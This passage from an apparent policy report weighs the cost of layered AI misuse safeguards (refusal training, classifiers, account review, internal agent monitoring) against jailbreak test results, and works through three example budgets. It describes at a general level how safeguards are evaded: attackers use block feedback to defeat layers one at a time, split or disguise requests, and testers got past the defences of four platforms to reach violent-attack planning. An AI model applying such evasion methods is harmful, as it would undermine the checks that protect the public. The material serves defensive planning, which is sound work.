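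A layer can also be running but cover very little. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI agents covers only 0.2% of some kinds of internal traffic. If an incident involved 100 exchanges of that kind, the chance that the monitor checked at least one would be about 18%. Checking everything would cost 500 times as much, so a company has to decide which routes to monitor in full.

Anthropic expanded its internal monitoring after its models acted outside their intended limits during testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is also building controls that prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. A similar rule for misuse filters would turn them on by default for every new access route and require someone to approve each exception. This would probably have prevented the contractor gap, since nobody seems to have decided to give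 50,000 outsiders unfiltered access.

### How long outside experts need

Outside testers attack the whole system as it runs, so they can find shared weaknesses that tests of single layers miss. But they check only the routes they have access to, so a tester who used Anthropic's ordinary programming interface would not have found the contractor gap.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023 and published its first analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. By then it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse had increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

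Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at AISI, gives times for this and two other comparisons:

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | 7 hours |
| Subject: other harmful content or biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Provider of the latest model | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Davies attributes the differences between subjects to companies' dedicated work on a few kinds of misuse. Money spent on protecting one subject may therefore do little for the others, and a model can look very secure in a company's biology tests but still produce other harmful content after ten minutes of effort. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a company can't rely on greater capability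 alone to make its next model resistant.

In the 2026 results, AISI often still needed only hours to break the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so there was no further 40-fold increase in the time needed. These results aren't directly comparable with the biology times, because cybersecurity is harder to filter and the testers had inside information. But they suggest that a skilled team still needs only about one working day to break a well-defended system.

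A seven-hour search is a small part of a project that takes months, so it won't deter a serious attacker unless the company also has effective bans and quick fixes. But the increase from ten minutes to seven hours would probably stop a casual user who would give up after half an hour.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The research group FAR AI instead measures what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300 in July, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking.

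GPT-5.6 therefore did well in one outside test and badly in another. The two groups may have differed in method and effort, and AISI's testers had live feedback on the classifiers' decisions. Mowshowitz also concludes from Anthropic's report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources are. A system that survives a bug bounty may not have faced attackers as skilled as AISI's testers.

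Jailbreaks still succeed against more recent models in a small share of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of new models, reported in November 2026 that jailbreak attempts seeking help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 25% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 47% chance against Neon.

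Attempts in Gray Swan's public contest appear to be far from independent. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had the same independent chance, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 26% ever succeeded, and those who did averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but a minority also seem to have found methods that worked and kept using them. The average success rate therefore overstates how often most people succeed and understates how often skilled ones do.

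### Telling users which layer blocked them

McKenzie and colleagues found that attackers can defeat layers one after another. Attacks on a research system succeeded on 71% of harmful requests when the attackers could tell which layer had blocked them, and on 33% when they had no access to the system. The two results came from different kinds of attack, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the feedback helped, though there is good reason to expect it to help a lot.

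A company that tells users which layer blocked them lets an attacker work on one layer at a time instead of having to defeat them all at once, even if the layers fail independently. This feedback is somewhat like a click in a combination lock. A lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million possible settings, but if each dial clicked at the right position, a thief could solve the dials one at a time and open the lock in at most 300 tries.

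The number of tries an attacker needs also affects how well bans work. If each failed try had a 1% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker would lose about three accounts over 300 tries and about 10,000 over a million.

A company should therefore show the same notice whichever layer acted, and keep the details in its own records. The notice can still name the general subject and explain how to appeal, which is most of what a legitimate user needs. Users can also tell whether a safeguard has affected their answer, which they couldn't under the hidden restriction that Anthropic dropped from Fable 5.

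Even with a uniform notice, if an answer stops halfway through, the user can tell that something was checking the output. A company could prevent this by holding back each answer until all of it has been checked. That delay may be reasonable for the few exchanges that a first-stage classifier has already flagged as suspicious.

Developers who build on the model have a stronger case for more detail about why a request was blocked, because they need to know whether to change their own instructions, their users' input or how their software handles a blocked answer. A provider could give verified customers the exact reason in a separate log and leave it out of the response. Someone who stole a customer's API key would then also need access to that log to learn which layer had blocked a request.

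## A worked budget for three services

The four layers differ in cost and in what gets past them, so no single budget suits every company. The table uses figures from the systems and tests already described, with a dash where they have none.

| Layer | Added compute | Delay | Effect on harmless users | Typical evasion | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Almost none | None | GPT-5.4 refused 30% of benign biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol 1% | Persistent jailbreaks | — |
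| Input classifier | Probably about 23% in Anthropic's first generation, almost none for a probe | None if it runs alongside the model | Google's probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts | Requests split into harmless-looking pieces | 1 to 10 days for many jailbreaks |
| Output classifier | About 1% for Anthropic's probe and exchange classifier | 0.13 to 1.12 seconds per check in one test, plus any time spent holding text | Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of traffic | Disguised answers | 1 to 10 days for many jailbreaks |
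| Account-level detection | Under 2% for self-assessment, plus staff | None, but it usually acts after the answer | Self-assessment flagged 1% of harmless conversations | New, stolen or shared accounts | — |

The figures for harmless users aren't directly comparable, because some count prompts and others count exchanges or whole conversations. The repair times for classifiers are Anthropic's own estimate. Clymer and colleagues assume a developer that updates both its model and its classifiers every 24 hours, but no company in these cases reports doing that.

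### The spending rule

A company should spend its next unit of money where it most reduces expected harm, after subtracting the harm to users it wrongly blocks. A unit is whatever the company can buy at once, such as a classifier or a day of staff time. Its value per dollar is

value = (H − L × F) / (C + S)

- *H* is the expected harm that the purchase prevents, in dollars.
- *F* is the number of additional harmless requests it blocks.
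- *L* is the average loss to a user whose harmless request is blocked.
- *C* is the cost of compute and engineering.
- *S* is the cost of staff.

The company buys the layer with the highest value, then recalculates the value of the others, because less harm is left to prevent. It stops when no remaining purchase has a value above 1.

The hardest term to estimate is *H*. If a single answer can do the harm, *H* is the number of harmful answers stopped times the average damage from each. For a long project such as building a weapon, Clymer and colleagues estimate the expected harm as

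expected harm = a × D × P

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, averaged over how long different people are willing to keep trying. They then subtract the harm that would happen without the AI model, since some people would succeed anyway.

Safeguards lower *P* by making people spend more time on evasion. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how much bans contribute by letting testers keep their accounts but telling them whenever they would have been banned. A second group measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the first group's evasion time for each ban.

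The stopping point matches a result in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a mathematical model of a firm that deploys AI and can pay to defend it. If *α* is the amount of AI the firm deploys and *λθ* combines the size of a possible loss with the AI's capability, the best amount to spend on defence is

d = α × (√(λθ) − 1) if λθ is above 1, and 0 otherwise

At a *λθ* of 4, the firm spends one unit on defence for each unit of AI. At 16, when the stakes are four times as high, it spends three. The firm in this model counts only its own losses. A company that sells access to an AI model will spend too little unless it also counts harm to people who aren't its customers.

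### When screening is cheap, people are the main cost

All the budgets that follow are illustrations. The invented service with 10 million exchanges a day might spend $100,000 a day running its main model. Screening would then cost $23,700 a day at the 23.7% overhead of the first Constitutional Classifiers, or about $1,000 at the 1% overhead of their successor.

The classifier flags 5,000 exchanges, of which 4,905 are harmless. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), which compares models and people at moderating videos, estimates staff cost by multiplying review time by an hourly rate. Using that method, if each flag takes three minutes and reviewers cost $40 an hour, reading all the flags takes 250 hours and costs $10,000. Suppose also that a user loses $1 on average when the service blocks a harmless request.

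| Cost per day | 23.7% overhead | 1% overhead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Screening | $23,700 | $1,000 |
| Staff review | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss to wrongly blocked users | $4,905 | $4,905 |
| Total | $38,605 | $15,905 |
| Screening as a share of the total | 61% | 6% |

With the older system, the company could save the most money by using less compute. With the newer one, halving the compute again would save only $500 a day, while halving the false flags would save about $7,360 in staff time and users' losses. The company should therefore be willing to use up to eight times as much compute on screening if that halves its false flags.

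Using less compute doesn't have to weaken the screening either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that, in one test on old attacks, a probe combined with a small classifier let through fewer attacks than the small classifier alone and used one-hundredth of the compute.

The next saving comes from choosing which flags people read. Reading a flag costs $2, but undoing a wrong block saves the user only $1, so review is worth its cost only if it finds attackers or prevents more expensive mistakes, such as wrongful bans.

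*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when automated moderation decisions should go to a person, tests how its results change when a review costs between 0.4 and 0.9 times as much as a mistake. If reviewers are always right, a review is worth its cost only when the chance of a mistake is higher than that ratio. At the study's baseline ratio of 0.64, the automated decision would need more than a 64% chance of being wrong. But if a review costs $2 and a wrongful ban costs a customer $200, the ratio is 0.01, and a person should check any ban with more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

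The value of a review also depends on what the reviewer can still change. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for ranking a model's answers for human review by the likely benefit of checking them, instead of by risk alone. With enough staff to review 20% of the answers, the two rankings were nearly tied on one measure, but ranking by benefit did better on another. That result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can act on. Applied to misuse, ranking by benefit would put a stolen account that is still active ahead of an equally alarming one that the company has already closed.

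### A general chatbot

Suppose the service is a general chatbot whose main problems are scams, harassment and self-harm. About 0.04% of its requests, or 4,000 a day, are harmful, and each harmful answer does $50 of damage on average.

Refusal training costs $2,000 a day when spread over the life of the model. It handles 90% of the harmful requests safely but also refuses 5,000 harmless ones. An exchange classifier costs another $2,000 a day, half of it for engineering. It stops 300 of the 400 harmful answers that remain and wrongly blocks 5,000 requests. It also scores the prompt before the model answers, so the company doesn't need a separate input classifier.

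Staff then use the classifier's 5,300 flags to find accounts to ban. If they read the most useful tenth, they prevent 40 more harmful answers a day. Reading the rest prevents only 10 more. For simplicity, we assume they never ban an innocent user.

| Purchase | Cost | Harm prevented | Loss to blocked users | Value per dollar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal training | $2,000 | $180,000 | $5,000 | 87.5 |
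| Exchange classifier | $2,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | 5.0 |
| Review of the top tenth of flags | $1,060 | $2,000 | $0 | 1.9 |
| Review of the other flags | $9,540 | $500 | $0 | 0.05 |

Refusal training gets the first unit, the exchange classifier the second and account-level detection the last. The company shouldn't pay people to read the other nine-tenths of the flags. The first two purchases are closer in value than they look in the table. The classifier would have a value of 72.5 if the company bought it before refusal training, and its value in the table is low mainly because the model already handles most harmful requests.

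A general chatbot also gets some much more dangerous requests. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each produced, in less than 12 hours, information that could help someone plan and carry out a violent attack. Each platform's safeguards denied a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the testers got around them with common techniques.

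This is a good reason to spend the review budget on accounts that trigger a serious block and then keep rewording the request. The company already has the warning signs, so it mostly has to pay for follow-up. But a suspension may not stop someone who can open another account, and 12 hours leaves little time for human review. Automatically limiting the account until someone has read the conversation would help more than reviewing it the next morning.

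### A model that could help with biological weapons

Now suppose the model could give significant help to someone making a biological weapon. It already refuses plain requests, but it still needs protection against people willing to look for a jailbreak.

In this example, ten people a year make a serious attempt, a success would cause $10 billion of damage, and the unprotected model raises each person's chance of success by one percentage point. The expected harm is 10 × $10 billion × 0.01, or $1 billion a year, which is about $2.7 million a day.

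A probe and an exchange classifier together prevent 80% of this harm for $2,000 a day. They also wrongly block 4,905 requests, mostly from scientists, who lose $20 each time. Account-level detection prevents half of the remaining harm and costs $12,000, with $10,000 for reading all the flags and $2,000 for self-assessment. Further refusal training costs $5,000 and prevents a tenth of the harm that still remains, without making the model refuse any more harmless requests.

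| Purchase | Cost | Harm prevented | Loss to blocked users | Value per dollar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe and exchange classifier | $2,000 | $2,160,000 | $98,100 | About 1,030 |
| Account-level detection | $12,000 | $270,000 | $0 | 22.5 |
| Further refusal training | $5,000 | $27,000 | $0 | 5.4 |

The first unit of the budget goes to the classifier, the second to account-level detection and the last to further refusal training. All three are worth funding, so the order matters only if money or staff are short. Reading every flag was a waste for the general chatbot, but it is worthwhile here because a single missed attacker could do great damage.

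Scientists lose $98,100 a day, about five times what the company pays for all three layers. A verification programme that halved that loss would be worth up to $49,000 a day. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the research organisation GovAI, treats access control as a safeguard in its own right, along with filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Either might be a better purchase than the last unit of refusal training.

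The company should also keep some money for repairs. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass their limit, so a repair within ten days would be in time. They also suggest buying jailbreaks on black markets when the price is within reach of a lone amateur, whom they define as having less than $30,000. A $30,000 jailbreak would cost as much as three days of reading flags in this example.

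### A small developer using another company's model

A small developer runs a homework app on a rented model, with 10,000 exchanges a day and a model bill of $100. The model's provider has already paid for refusal training, so the model refuses 90% of the four harmful requests the app receives each day. As with the general chatbot, each harmful answer does $50 of damage and each wrong block costs a user $1.

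OpenAI's moderation API is free, so the main cost is two days of an engineer's time, or $1,200 at $75 an hour. If the API catches 74% of the remaining harmful answers, its average on direct requests in the BELLS-O tests, it prevents about $5,400 of harm a year. If it also blocks five harmless requests a day, users lose $1,825 a year. After subtracting that loss, the API's value is about $3.0 per dollar spent.

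The second unit goes to account-level detection, using a safety identifier for each user. Suppose that without identifiers there is a 10% chance each year that one abusive user gets the whole app cut off for 30 days, and the app earns $500 a day. Identifiers then save $1,500 a year on average and take a day's work costing $600, which gives a value of 2.5. The difference between the two values is too small to mean much, and the developer can do both jobs in three days.

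Refusal training gets the last unit, because the developer can't retrain the model and can only write better instructions or choose a different model. Running its own filter wouldn't make sense for the developer either, because renting a suitable chip at $2 an hour would cost $17,520 a year and prevent at most another $1,900 of harm.

Even for an app this small, reading five flags a day at $2 each would cost $3,650 a year, three times as much as installing the filter. The developer would do better to let the filter act automatically and to read only users' complaints.

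A larger customer could also use Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but a homework app may not be eligible, and it probably has no security team to investigate the reports.

### Which assumptions change the order

Most of these inputs are guesses, so it is useful to know how wrong they would have to be before the company should spend differently.

**Severity.** If a harmful answer from the general chatbot does $5 of damage instead of $50, only refusal training is still worth funding, and its value falls to 6.5. The classifier's value becomes negative because its cost to harmless users exceeds the damage it prevents, and reviewing the top flags isn't worth it either.

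For the biology model, the estimated harm would have to fall from $1 billion a year to about $50 million to change the order. Below that, the company would do better to run the classifier without blocking anything and send its flags to reviewers. An error that large is quite possible, since nobody knows how many people will try or how much the model would help them.

Whether one answer is enough to do the harm matters even more. If it is, account-level detection will usually come too late. In the biology example, detection stays in second place only if it prevents at least 24% of the harm that gets past the classifier. If it prevents 5%, its value is 2.25, and further refusal training takes second place with a value of about 10.8.

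**The share of harmful users.** If 400 of the chatbot's daily requests are harmful instead of 4,000, the result is almost the same as cutting severity to a tenth, and only refusal training is worth buying. With 40,000 harmful requests, the order stays the same, but the classifier's value rises to 72.5.

If attempts to misuse the biology model fall from ten a year to one, the order stays the same, but further refusal training is no longer worth its cost. The classifier still has a value of 59. Screening against rare but very severe misuse can therefore be worth buying even if almost every flag is wrong.

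The chatbot's classifier ranks below account review if a wrong block costs the user more than about $2.24. If the company instead sends flagged requests to a weaker model and the loss drops to 10 cents, the classifier's value rises from 5.0 to 7.25. The threshold is lower for the homework app, where identifiers should take priority over the filter if a wrong block costs more than about $1.32.

In the biology example, the company should stop blocking and rely on reviewers first only if a block costs the average scientist at least about $400. A block could cost a laboratory that much if it loses a week's work, but probably not a student with a homework question. Exempting verified laboratories would remove the most expensive blocks and leave the classifier in place for everyone else.

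The chatbot's classifier was expected to stop 300 of the 400 harmful answers that got past refusal training. If the same disguises fool both layers and the classifier stops only 100, the loss to blocked users equals the harm it prevents. Account review should then come second, provided that it uses different evidence, such as how fast an account sends requests or which other accounts it resembles.

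The biology budget has the same weakness. Reviewers who read only the classifier's flags will never notice an attacker whose jailbreak doesn't trigger it. If that pushes account-level detection below the 24% threshold, the company should fund further refusal training first, as long as the training stops attacks that the classifier misses. The company can test this before spending the money by running the attacks that got past the classifier through each of the other layers.
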